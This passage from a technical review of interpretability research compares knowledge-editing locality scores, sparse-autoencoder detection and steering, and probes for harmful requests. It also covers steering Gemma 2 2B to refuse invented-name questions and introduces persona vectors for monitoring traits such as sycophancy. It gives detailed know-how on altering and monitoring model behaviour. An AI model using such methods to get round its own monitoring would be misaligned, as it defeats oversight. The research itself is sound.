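| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 41.9% |
| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 58.1% | 1.8% | 42.5% |
| KLOD, threshold 85% | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 60.8% |
| KLOD, threshold near 100% | – | 62.4% | 19.5% | 57.7% |

The two older methods scored very well on edit success but changed nearly all the unrelated predictions. KLOD preserved far more of them and almost all of the model's general ability. Most of the gain came from keeping the other answers in proportion. Without this step, locality fell to 9.2%.

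The last two rows show that a higher threshold makes the new fact more likely to survive rephrasing but changes more unrelated predictions. Even at 85%, more than half of those predictions changed. KLOD did better on ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, where its locality was 86% after 3,000 edits and around 60% after 150,000, compared with about 30% for LocFT-BF after 150,000.

### What locality scores miss

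*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) found no noticeable correlation across editing methods between edit success and locality, which is how well an edit leaves unrelated facts unchanged. Locality also varied by subject, with one method scoring nearly 80% on places and about 50% on art in the same Llama 3 model. A developer who tested only unrelated facts about places would have underestimated the damage to facts about art.

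A deeper problem with the usual scores is that most compare the edited model with an answer key instead of the original model. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, examined 2,000 of the ZsRE questions that researchers use to measure locality. Llama 3's answers agreed with the key on only about 33% of them before any edit, so wrong answers after an edit don't necessarily mean that the edit damaged what the model knew.

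On the other 67%, the model still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right, because the standard test supplies the earlier part of the correct answer before the model predicts the next token. A model given "Massachusetts" can continue with "Institute of Technology" even if it has no information about where the person in the question works.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model's next-token predictions before and after the edits. The table shows their results for Llama 3 after 2,000 edits. Its last column gives the share of unrelated questions for which the most likely next token stayed the same.

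| Dataset and method | Usual locality score | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, unedited | 89.3% | 100% |
| CounterFact, MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| CounterFact, AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| ZsRE, unedited | 38.6% | 100% |
| ZsRE, MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| ZsRE, AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| ZsRE, PMET | 47.8% | 13.1% |

On CounterFact, the usual score fell by about two points while roughly a quarter of the predictions changed. On ZsRE, the methods in the table that changed the most predictions got the highest scores, above the unedited model's. One possible reason is that thousands of edits taught the model to answer in the dataset's style. When ten editing methods were ranked by the usual scores, their order on one dataset had almost no relation to their order on the other. The new measures gave much more consistent rankings.

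However, a changed token isn't always damage. The model may have started the same answer with a different word, or replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The measure also covers only the first token of the answer. It works best as a sensitive first check, and someone still has to read the answers to find out which changes matter.

A high edit success rate can also be misleading. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, edited models to say that the actress Danielle Darrieux's native language is English, then asked them to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After CounterFact edits of this kind made with MEMIT, Llama 3 gave the new answer 98% of the time on the ordinary prompt and 69% on the negated one, where that answer contradicts the edit. The edits seem to have linked names to new words more than they taught the model facts.

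The unedited model may also have handled "not" badly, and on one of the four datasets the new answer came after the negated prompt less than 10% of the time. But a second test gave similar results. When Liu and colleagues edited a Qwen model with MEMIT and asked it whether the new CounterFact statements were true or false, it was right 37% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

REVIVE's developers acknowledge that they did not use these newer tests. Jeong and colleagues did compare a model's full output probabilities before and after editing with KLOD, and found much smaller changes than with the other methods, but they mostly used prompts from the editing datasets. GLUE's short classification tasks are unlikely to reveal the kind of side effect Pope and colleagues found in free-form answers.

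## Sparse autoencoder features as tools for finding and for steering

Unlike causal tracing, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require a researcher to start with a particular fact in mind. SAE features can be used both to detect concepts in text and to steer models towards or away from those concepts, which lets researchers compare finding and changing with the same tool.

### How an SAE works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder takes x, the list of activations at one position in a text, and computes a much longer list z, with one number for each feature. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from z:

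z = σ(xE + a)

x̂ = zD + b

E and D are tables of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt copy. The function σ sets most features to zero. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, it removes any value below a threshold that training sets separately for each feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

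‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term measures the error in the copy, and the second adds a penalty for every active feature. A larger λ leaves fewer features active but makes the copy less accurate. A single passage usually involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent, so researchers hope each feature will stand for one concept.

Every feature has two directions. Its column in E measures how strongly the feature is present, and researchers use it for detection. Its row in D is what the feature contributes to the copy, and they use it for steering. If a researcher fixes feature f at a strength α and leaves everything else alone, the activations change by

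(α − current strength of f) × (row f of D)

This is the steering formula from earlier, with a row of the decoder as the vector.

The best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the best one for changing it. Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is the strength of a concept plus unrelated noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But when the concept gets stronger, only the first number changes, so the best direction for changing it is (1, 0). Steering along the detector's direction would also lower the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept.

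### What a wrong label costs

Training produces features without labels, and there are too many for people to label by hand. Researchers usually show a language model some texts in which a feature is strongly active and others in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can test the label by having a model mark which new texts fit it and comparing the marks with the feature's activity.

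The labels are often wrong or incomplete. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a feature that identified examples connected with Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, for mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on a French translation, where it did not activate at all on the French phrase.

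Suppose a researcher wants to know what triggers a model's biased answers and takes the 20 features that best predict them, six of which have wrong labels. The researcher can test each label directly by marking which prompts contain the named concept and checking whether the bias occurs with it. The six wrong labels will probably fail, wasting six checks. As *Position* points out, the researcher no longer needs the feature once the concept has a name, so the feature's unreliability does no further harm. A wrong label can still make a search miss something, though. Anyone who looked for Italy by reading the labels would have overlooked the Italy feature.

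The effect of steering depends on what the feature represents, not on its label. If a developer trusted the wrong label and amplified the Italy feature to make a model write about scientific authors, the model would probably write more about Italy in every answer. In the earlier formula, the wrong label adds c to the work of a search, but in a repair it removes the benefit B and leaves the side effects H.

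### AxBench's scores for detection and steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs against simpler methods for both finding and steering. They took 500 concepts from Gemma Scope's automatic labels and used two Gemma 2 models, with two billion and nine billion parameters. For each concept, they generated 144 training examples, half of which contained it, and about 72 test examples. The test examples included hard negatives, which used a related word in a different sense, such as a text about a river bank for a concept about banking.

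For steering, the models answered everyday instructions while each method pushed them to bring in the concept. Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for the steering vectors, chose the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

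score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. A 0 on any rating makes the whole score 0, so a fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge scores 0 if it ignores the question.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuned changes to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | – | 0.676 |
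| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen on training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference-in-means subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from the average activations of texts with it. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The scores are averages over both models, except the score for fine-tuning all the weights, which covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts.

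SAEs did badly at steering in AxBench, but they also trailed on detection, so the benchmark doesn't show that they are good at finding concepts and bad at changing behaviour. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the result to the automatic labels, and the two SAE rows support this for detection. Choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, close to the simpler methods, but did not improve steering.

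The linear probe is clearer evidence that detection and steering differ. It was one of the best detectors, but it scored lower on steering than an SAE feature with a possibly wrong label. The probe may have learned a direction like (1, −1) in the two-number example. Difference-in-means steered better than the probe, which may be because averaging tends to cancel the noise and would bring its direction closer to (1, 0). ReFT-r1 was good at detection and fairly good at steering, so a single direction can do both if it is trained for both.

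Wu and colleagues also tested detection of rare concepts. They added 3,600 negative examples, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept, and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Depending on the model and layer, F1 fell from 0.90–0.93 to 0.71–0.79 for difference-in-means and from 0.70–0.78 to 0.24–0.32 for SAEs.

### Harder tests of detection, and Google DeepMind's decision

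Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs might have an advantage as detectors. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained several kinds of classifier on a model's raw activations and other classifiers on the SAE features that differed most between the two classes. If SAE features correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns when the data is poor.

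The researchers chose the best classifier for each task using one set of examples and scored it on another, so that the selection would not inflate the score. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average score. SAEs also gave no overall improvement when training examples were few or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, they did no better than ordinary classifiers when some labels were wrong, and often did worse on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts.

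An earlier study by other researchers found a small advantage for SAEs, which Kantamneni and colleagues suggest may be due to a weak comparison. When they let the SAE classifiers use every token in a text instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary classifiers a good way to use every token, the share fell to 8.7%.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on a safety problem, detecting harmful requests. In *Negative results for sparse autoencoders on downstream tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on requests that included some jailbreaks and tested them on other requests with new jailbreaks. A linear probe was almost perfect even on the new requests. Single SAE features did worse. Combinations of five or more features nearly matched the probe on requests like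 those in training but transferred less well to new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority. It said its own results would not have justified this alone, but AxBench, the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, and a negative result on unlearning added to the evidence. It still recommends SAEs for investigating puzzling behaviour. During the project, SAE features had revealed that the harmful and harmless training requests differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, so SAEs had helped clean the training data for the winning probe.

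Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, replied that the experiment did not test how well SAEs break activations into concepts. Even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe, because a probe trained on good examples can already find a useful direction. That seems right, so the result is only limited evidence about how useful SAEs are for understanding models. But a developer who only wants to detect harmful requests still has good reason to use the probe, which is more accurate and takes less compute.

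### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* tries to reconcile these failures with the cases where SAEs have worked. In AxBench and the probing studies, the researcher names a concept and the method has to detect it or bring it into an answer. *Position* argues that SAEs are at a disadvantage here because their features contain less information than the activations they imperfectly copy, and because developers have already trained models to follow prompts. SAEs do better when the researcher is trying to discover the concept.

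In one of its examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, selected features that predicted how many readers engaged with the headlines, labelled them and tested the labels as hypotheses. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and people rated them as more helpful. In another example, a model wrote a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme.

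The original 2025 paper argued that SAEs are suited to discovering unknown concepts, not to acting on known ones. The revised version, for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, says more cautiously that SAEs "may be less effective" with known concepts, and mentions several recent successes with them.

This distinction differs from the one between finding and changing. Detecting harmful requests is a finding task, but the concept is already known, and a simple probe outperformed SAEs. A developer who steers a model to remove a fault must also already know what to remove. If *Position* is right, SAEs are most useful in an audit, before anyone has identified the fault, and other methods may be better for monitoring and repairing it afterwards.

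Marks describes a possible exception. Suppose a classifier that predicts professions from biographies relies on gender, and gender and profession go together in all the labelled data. A probe would then have no examples from which to learn gender separately, but a person could still read the labels of SAE features and remove those about gender. Marks and colleagues had done this, but Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also works well on that task. The argument still applies to concepts that are harder to delete from a text.

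Kantamneni and colleagues' results also qualify the case for using SAEs to find faults. One SAE feature led them to notice that a standard grammar dataset contained many wrong labels. Another revealed that, in a dataset for detecting AI-written text, the AI text was more likely to end in a full stop and the human text in a space. Finding these problems first with SAEs has some value, but the researchers later found that an ordinary classifier could also expose both.

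### Is intervention the right test?

In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) regard intervention as a fundamental goal of interpretability, because people usually want to understand models in order to control them. Intervening also tests whether an explanation is correct. If a feature stands for references to Paris, strengthening it should make the model write more about Paris.

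Bhalla and colleagues tested steering on four models, using ten simple topics, such as coffee, snow and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts that left room for any of them. They measured how often the topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and probes did worse than the logit lens, a method that translates activations directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this partly to frequent errors in the labels of SAE features. All the methods tended to make the text less coherent, and prompting gave better results.

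The test is sensible for anyone who plans to steer with a feature. Detection scores can't replace it. In Guo and colleagues' example, removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish". A feature that fails the test can still be useful for detection, just as a fever is a good sign of infection even though lowering it doesn't kill the bacteria. Passing the test is limited evidence that a feature detects well, since Wang and Veitch changed a model's truthfulness by editing attention heads that were poor at detecting it.

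Researchers can use a feature to suggest a hypothesis and an intervention to check it. In the rhyming example, intervention experiments supported the idea that the model had planned ahead. Such an intervention only has to show what the feature does, and it can damage the model's other answers without affecting any user.

### Better labels, and steering close to LoRA

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to name features. They recorded how often each feature was active in each post and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. They scored the matches as if only one post in 1,000 had the tag, which penalises false positives heavily. They then discarded features with little apparent effect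 on the model's output and kept the best 50 matches.

With these features, steering on several forums came close to the score that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on another layer and the four other forums, so the improvement is unlikely to come only from tuning.

The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE score comes from the forum tags, which were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher with the new tags, and LoRA might have too if Jørgensen and Hansen had retrained it on them. They point out that SAE steering had almost caught up with prompting on the concept rating alone, which easier tags would not fully explain. That result supports the claim that the new labels are better, but not the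 claim that SAEs match LoRA.

The method also keeps only concepts for which it finds a good feature, whereas AxBench required a feature for every concept. A developer repairing a particular fault likewise needs a feature for that fault, and the SAE may not have a suitable one, even if its 50 best features all steer well.

Another of Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggests that detection and steering are more closely linked than AxBench implies. Removing the step that screens features for their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so features chosen almost entirely for matching a tag often steered the model towards that topic. Much of the earlier failure may have come from wrong labels or unsuitable features, rather than from anything that prevents a good detector from steering well. Even so, they call feature steering "controlled" damage to the model and consider it more useful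 for research than in products.

### Using an SAE to choose where to edit

In *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection*, Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026) propose using SAEs as "stethoscopes, not scalpels", which means using them to choose which layers to change and using another method to make the change. They were trying to improve Gemma 3 4B at number theory, not to repair a safety fault.

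They first fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 3,865 number theory problems and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. The difference, ΔW, is the edit. For each SAE feature, they then calculated

specificity = average activity on number theory / average activity on other subjects

and gave each layer the score of its most specific feature. Fourteen of the 34 layers scored at least 4. In those layers they added αΔW to the original weights, where α sets the strength, and they left the other layers unchanged.

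For comparison, the researchers filtered the edit through the SAE, keeping only the part of ΔW along the decoder directions of the number theory features. This kept 2.1% of the edit's size with an SAE of 16,000 features per layer, and 3.5% with one of 262,000.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Number theory accuracy | Maths subjects with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.6% | – |
| Edit in all 34 layers | 30.0% | 0 of 7 |
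| Edit filtered through SAE features | 33.9% | 0 of 7 |
| Unfiltered edit in 14 chosen layers | 39.4% | 5 of 7 |

Lei and colleagues attribute the filter's failure to a mismatch between decoder directions, which describe patterns in activations, and ΔW, which describes a change in the calculations that produce those activations. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of filtering the edit from the effect of making it very small. The best filtered version used a strength of 0.70, so it changed the weights only about 2% as much as the unfiltered edit in the same layers. A fairer test would have scaled the filtered edit up to the size of the unfiltered one.

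Lei and colleagues tuned some of their settings on the test problems. They say they chose the threshold of 4 on separate validation problems, but they compared strengths, and ranked more than 30 combinations of layers, strengths and training data, on the same 540 number theory problems they used for the headline result. That result, 39.4%, is the highest score in the ranking.

The choice of strength probably exaggerates the result only a little. The six reported strengths between 0.70 and 1.10 gave an average of 38.7%. The reported p-value for the gain in number theory is 0.0007, and it is still about 0.02 when multiplied by 30 to allow for the number of combinations. So the edit probably improved the model, although testing it on new problems would give a better estimate of how much.

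It is less certain that the SAE identified the right layers. Raising the threshold to 4.5 removed the three lowest-scoring of the 14 layers, and most of the gain disappeared. Removing three others, including the highest-scoring one, made little difference to number theory and gave a significant gain in one more subject. If the score measured how much a layer mattered, the opposite should have happened. Lei and colleagues also tried a hand-picked block of middle layers, which gave a smaller but still significant gain. They report no test with randomly chosen layers, which would show whether the SAE was needed or whether editing fewer layers was enough. Hase and colleagues' causal tracing results are a reason to run that test.

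All seven subjects were branches of maths, so the finding that none got significantly worse doesn't show whether there were side effects outside maths. Even within maths, accuracy in algebra fell from 61% to about 50% when Lei and colleagues added a second edit, for counting and probability, at full strength.

### How much accuracy feature steering costs

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the side effects of Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into changes to SAE features. The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them and chooses a new value for each.

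The experiment used 14 such requests, from being concise to being misleading, and 171 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, three for each of its 57 subjects. Two Llama models had to reason through each question before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated how well the reasoning showed the requested behaviour and how coherent it was, both on five-point scales.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Behaviour, 70B model | Accuracy, 70B model |
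|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but it reduced accuracy and coherence. On the smaller model, the behaviour score rose by 0.36 points, while accuracy fell by 20 percentage points and coherence fell from 4.6 to 2.2. On the larger model, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points and coherence fell from 4.9 to 3.9.

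The damage varied widely between requests. Steering the smaller model to be concise left its accuracy at 60.8%, only slightly below normal. Steering it to be educational and accessible reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. Some of the lost accuracy came from answers, often incoherent, that never reached a final choice in the required format, which Sprejer and colleagues counted as wrong. Prompting for the same behaviours did not reduce average accuracy, so the loss came mainly from the steering and not from a conflict between behaviours such as humour and correct answers.

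Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength. A weaker setting would probably do less damage but also change the behaviour less. Wu and colleagues found that every steering vector they tested made models worse at following instructions as its strength increased. The results show what a user of the default settings would have got, but not whether a lower strength would better balance the change in behaviour against the damage.

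A developer could also limit the damage by steering only when a detector flags the fault. If the detector flagged 5% of requests and accuracy on those fell by 20 points, overall accuracy would fall by one point. But harmless requests flagged by mistake would get worse answers.

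## A model that recognises invented names but still makes up answers about them

Google's Gemma 2 2B will usually give an answer when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found that the model made up answers to about 70% of questions like this, even though its activations distinguished invented names from real ones perfectly. AxBench's linear probes similarly detected concepts well but steered badly. Galeone and colleagues tried to explain this gap by measuring the angle between the direction that detects a fault and the direction that corrects it.

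### How to compare two directions

The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cosine = (a · b) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If a developer pushes the activations one unit along a detecting direction, the cosine is the distance the activations move along the correcting direction. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 activations at each position, so two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine typically differs from zero by about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

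Galeone and colleagues built two detectors for invented names. The first is the difference between the model's mean activations on questions about invented names and on questions about real ones. They made the second by hand from the model's output weights, which hold a list of 2,304 numbers for every token. Adding a token's list to the activations makes that token more likely. They averaged the lists for cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracted the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average for words like "Yes" from the average for words like "cannot".

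For comparison, Galeone and colleagues looked at a behaviour that is easy to control. When asked for JSON, a standard data format, Gemma always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. They subtracted the output weights for the marker from those for an opening curly bracket. The resulting direction distinguished wrapped answers from clean ones, and adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers from every answer. None of 100 random directions of the same size did so. This is about the easiest case possible, because the behaviour depends on which of the two tokens comes first, and the direction raises the bracket's score and lowers the marker's.

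### Good detectors with very different effects

A linear probe detected invented names with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 of 26 onwards. Galeone and colleagues used 50 clearly invented names, and some of the signal may come from how unusual they look. The size of the name's input representation, before the model has computed anything, was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly.

They then tried to use several of these signals to make the model refuse:

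| Signal | As a detector | Effect of intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | AUROC 1.000 | Fewer refusals, more made-up answers |
| Hand-picked detector | AUROC about 1 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| One SAE feature, amplified up to 50 times | Active for 88% of invented names and no real ones | No change in refusals, two correct answers lost |

The hand-picked detector has a cosine of 0.12 with the refusal direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and the difference-in-means detector has a cosine of −0.06. The two detectors are also nearly perpendicular to each other, so there is no single detecting direction.

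Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between the detector and the refusal direction in four models, and they regard this small positive value as a consistent property of language models. Their choice of words could explain much of it. Both directions favour "I" and count against "The", while "It" has opposite signs in the two. If the words' weight vectors were equally long and otherwise unrelated, this overlap would produce a cosine of 0.11. That estimate is only rough because real words are related. But they used the same word lists for every model, so the overlap could help explain why the result is consistent.

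In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Amplifying it produced almost 100% refusal on 100 questions about unknown people, films, songs and cities, so "failed control" is also too strong a description of what is possible in this model. They looked for the most general feature across all layers and found the best ones in the middle of the network, whereas Galeone and colleagues used a feature from layer 22 of the same model. They also steered from the end of the name onwards, with a push about twice the size of the activations. Layer, position and strength can evidently decide whether a detector works as a control. But the same push made the model refuse a question about a well-known basketball player, so applying it to every question would be a poor repair.

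### Does copying the name drown out the signal?

Galeone and colleagues propose that the model's tendency to copy the most prominent name overwhelms the detection signal. In the last layer, the activations for the Norlandia question gave "Nor", the start of the name, a probability of about 99%. The part of the activations along the detecting direction was typically one-twelfth the size of the rest, and removing it barely changed the prediction. The researchers also calculated that this part lowered the scores of refusal words such as "fictional" and raised the score of "The", a common start to a made-up answer.

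The ratio of 12 is weak evidence. Any one direction among 2,304 usually holds a small share of the activations, and the rest would be around 50 times as large as the share in a random direction. The imbalance was even greater for real names, as Galeone and colleagues point out, so it can't by itself explain what goes wrong with invented ones. In another experiment, they switched off the attention heads from layer 17 onwards. Refusals of invented names rose from 60% to 75%, while correct answers to real questions fell from 100% to 95%. Something in the later layers therefore seems to reduce refusals, but the experiment doesn't show that copying is the cause.

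### Turning the detector 15 degrees

If the detecting direction is nearly perpendicular to refusal, a developer can try turning it part of the way:

rotated direction = cos θ × (detecting direction) + sin θ × (the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it)

With θ at 15 degrees, the result is still very close to the hand-picked detector, but its cosine with the refusal direction triples, from 0.12 to 0.37. Galeone and colleagues chose this angle after trying several on 20 invented and 20 real names, then tested it on new questions:

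| Test questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 obviously invented names | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| 30 plausible inventions, such as the Treaty of Valmora | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| 25 well-known facts | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| 20 obscure facts | 100% correct | 95% correct |
| 10 real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

Steering clearly increased refusals, but the rotation may have contributed little. In the trial used to choose the angle, the model refused 17 of the 20 invented names with the unrotated detector and 18 with the rotated one. Galeone and colleagues did not run the unrotated detector on the new questions. On an earlier set of 100 invented names, the model still made up about 40% of its answers with the unrotated detector, while here it did not refuse about a third of the invented names with the rotated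 one.

They report that the repair wrongly refused one of 55 real questions, about a painting by Hieronymus Bosch, which gives a false positive rate of 1.8%. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 9.7%. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions concern plausible invented names. The repair would prevent 47 made-up answers. It would also wrongly refuse about 180 real questions at the reported rate, but that number could be as low as five or as high as 960 across the confidence interval. The test is too small to show whether the repair does more good than harm.

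### Choosing what to repair

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions predicts if steering will fix a fault, and concluded that it does not. When they built a detector for the code markers from activations, it too was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removed them, yet the markers were easy to remove. The two directions matched perfectly in the JSON case because the same direction was used for both jobs. The controlling direction for the markers also detected them well, with an AUROC of about 1, while the one for invented names reached only 0.7. How well the controlling direction works as a detector may be a more useful check, though two behaviours are too few to establish this.

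A detector's AUROC also doesn't reliably predict whether pushing the model along its direction will reduce made-up answers. The difference in means and the hand-picked detector both had AUROCs of about 1, but pushing along one increased made-up answers and pushing along the other reduced them. A developer therefore has to try the intervention and measure its benefits and side effects.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared a range of directions given by

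w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means and Σ describes how much examples of the same kind vary. A small λ discounts directions with a lot of irrelevant variation, which helps detection in the same way as subtracting the noise in the earlier two-number example. A large λ leaves something close to the plain difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, steering worked best nearer the difference in means than detection did. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text. For sentiment, it steered about as well.

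The difference in means worked for Sadeghi and Becker but backfired for Galeone and colleagues, possibly because they compared different things. Galeone and colleagues compared two kinds of question. In an experiment on obscure facts, Sadeghi and Becker compared questions that the model got wrong or declined in all six attempts with questions it got right at least once. The model had declined most of the first group, so the direction largely captured the difference between declining and answering. Steering along it turned 18–44% of inconsistent wrong answers into admissions of not knowing, and lost 1–7% of correct answers. But it changed only 2–5% of the most confident errors, those the model repeated in at least four of five further samples.

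Detection can help predict steerability if researchers measure how well wanted and unwanted answers separate along the direction they plan to use. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divided the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within each group. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's preferences. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found a similar relationship for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. In Braun's examples, a fitted classifier could separate the two kinds of answer almost completely even for a behaviour that steered badly, although they overlapped along the difference in means. A perfect AUROC for a probe therefore doesn't show that a behaviour will steer well. Even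 when the separation was measured along the steering direction, steering moved about a third of individual answers the wrong way. Both studies used multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well the measure works for free-form answers.

Researchers who look only at what they can detect could also rule out repairs that work. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested 12 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, on six models. In 10 of the 72 task-model combinations, steering worked even though the logit lens did not reveal the right answer in any layer. The reverse happened in only three. A more flexible probe detected the information in five of those ten.

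When steering fails, a detector can still help decide which answers to withhold. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of the 29 ways of steering corrected these errors. A separate probe for correct answers reached an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions, which is not very accurate but is better than the five other measures of uncertainty Liu tried. Gemma's detector for invented names is much better, so software around the model could use it to withhold answers without changing any activations, although a false positive would withhold a correct answer.

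### Steerability can appear late in training

Steering's effectiveness can also depend on how far training has progressed. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) tested versions of CrystalCoder, a seven-billion-parameter model, saved at successive points in its training. They briefly trained each version on dialogue, steered it towards an emotion and had ChatGPT rate the emotion in its answers. Steering towards anger had little effect until about 68% of the way through training, then quickly became much stronger. Even before then, the model could write angrily when prompted. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while steering towards sadness, surprise and disgust began to work later and had weak effects.

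Steering began to work as examples of each emotion became easier to separate with a linear method. That seems to conflict with the results for invented names, which were perfectly separable but hard to act on. Both results could hold if separability is necessary for steering but not sufficient. She and colleagues studied only two models of this size and relied on ChatGPT to rate emotion.

Later training can also change how a detector behaves. In Gemma 2 2B, the cosine between the hand-picked detector and refusal was 0.1197 before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, and 0.1200 afterwards. But real names scored higher on the detector than invented ones before this training, and lower afterwards. A developer who reuses a detector or steering direction on a new version of a model therefore needs to test it again, even if the cosine is unchanged. Galeone and colleagues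 also found that the steering strength that worked on Gemma 2 2B did not suit other models, and that the larger Gemma 2 9B resisted the same kind of steering.

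## Persona vectors, one measurement used to monitor, to filter data and to intervene

In Gemma, the directions that detected invented names almost perfectly were poor at correcting the answers. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) reports more success in using one direction for several purposes. The researchers extracted one vector for each character trait, such as sycophancy. They used it to monitor a model for the trait, predict how training on a dataset would affect the trait, pick out individual training examples, and steer the model during and after training. Because the direction is the same in each case, the results show how much precision each use requires.

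### Extracting a direction from contrasting prompts

The method starts from a trait's name and a short description, from which a language model writes the prompts. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), who reused the method in *Shifting the Gradient*, give the steps:

1. The model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, once under an instruction to show it and once under an instruction to do the opposite.
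2. A judge model discards answers that did not follow their instruction.
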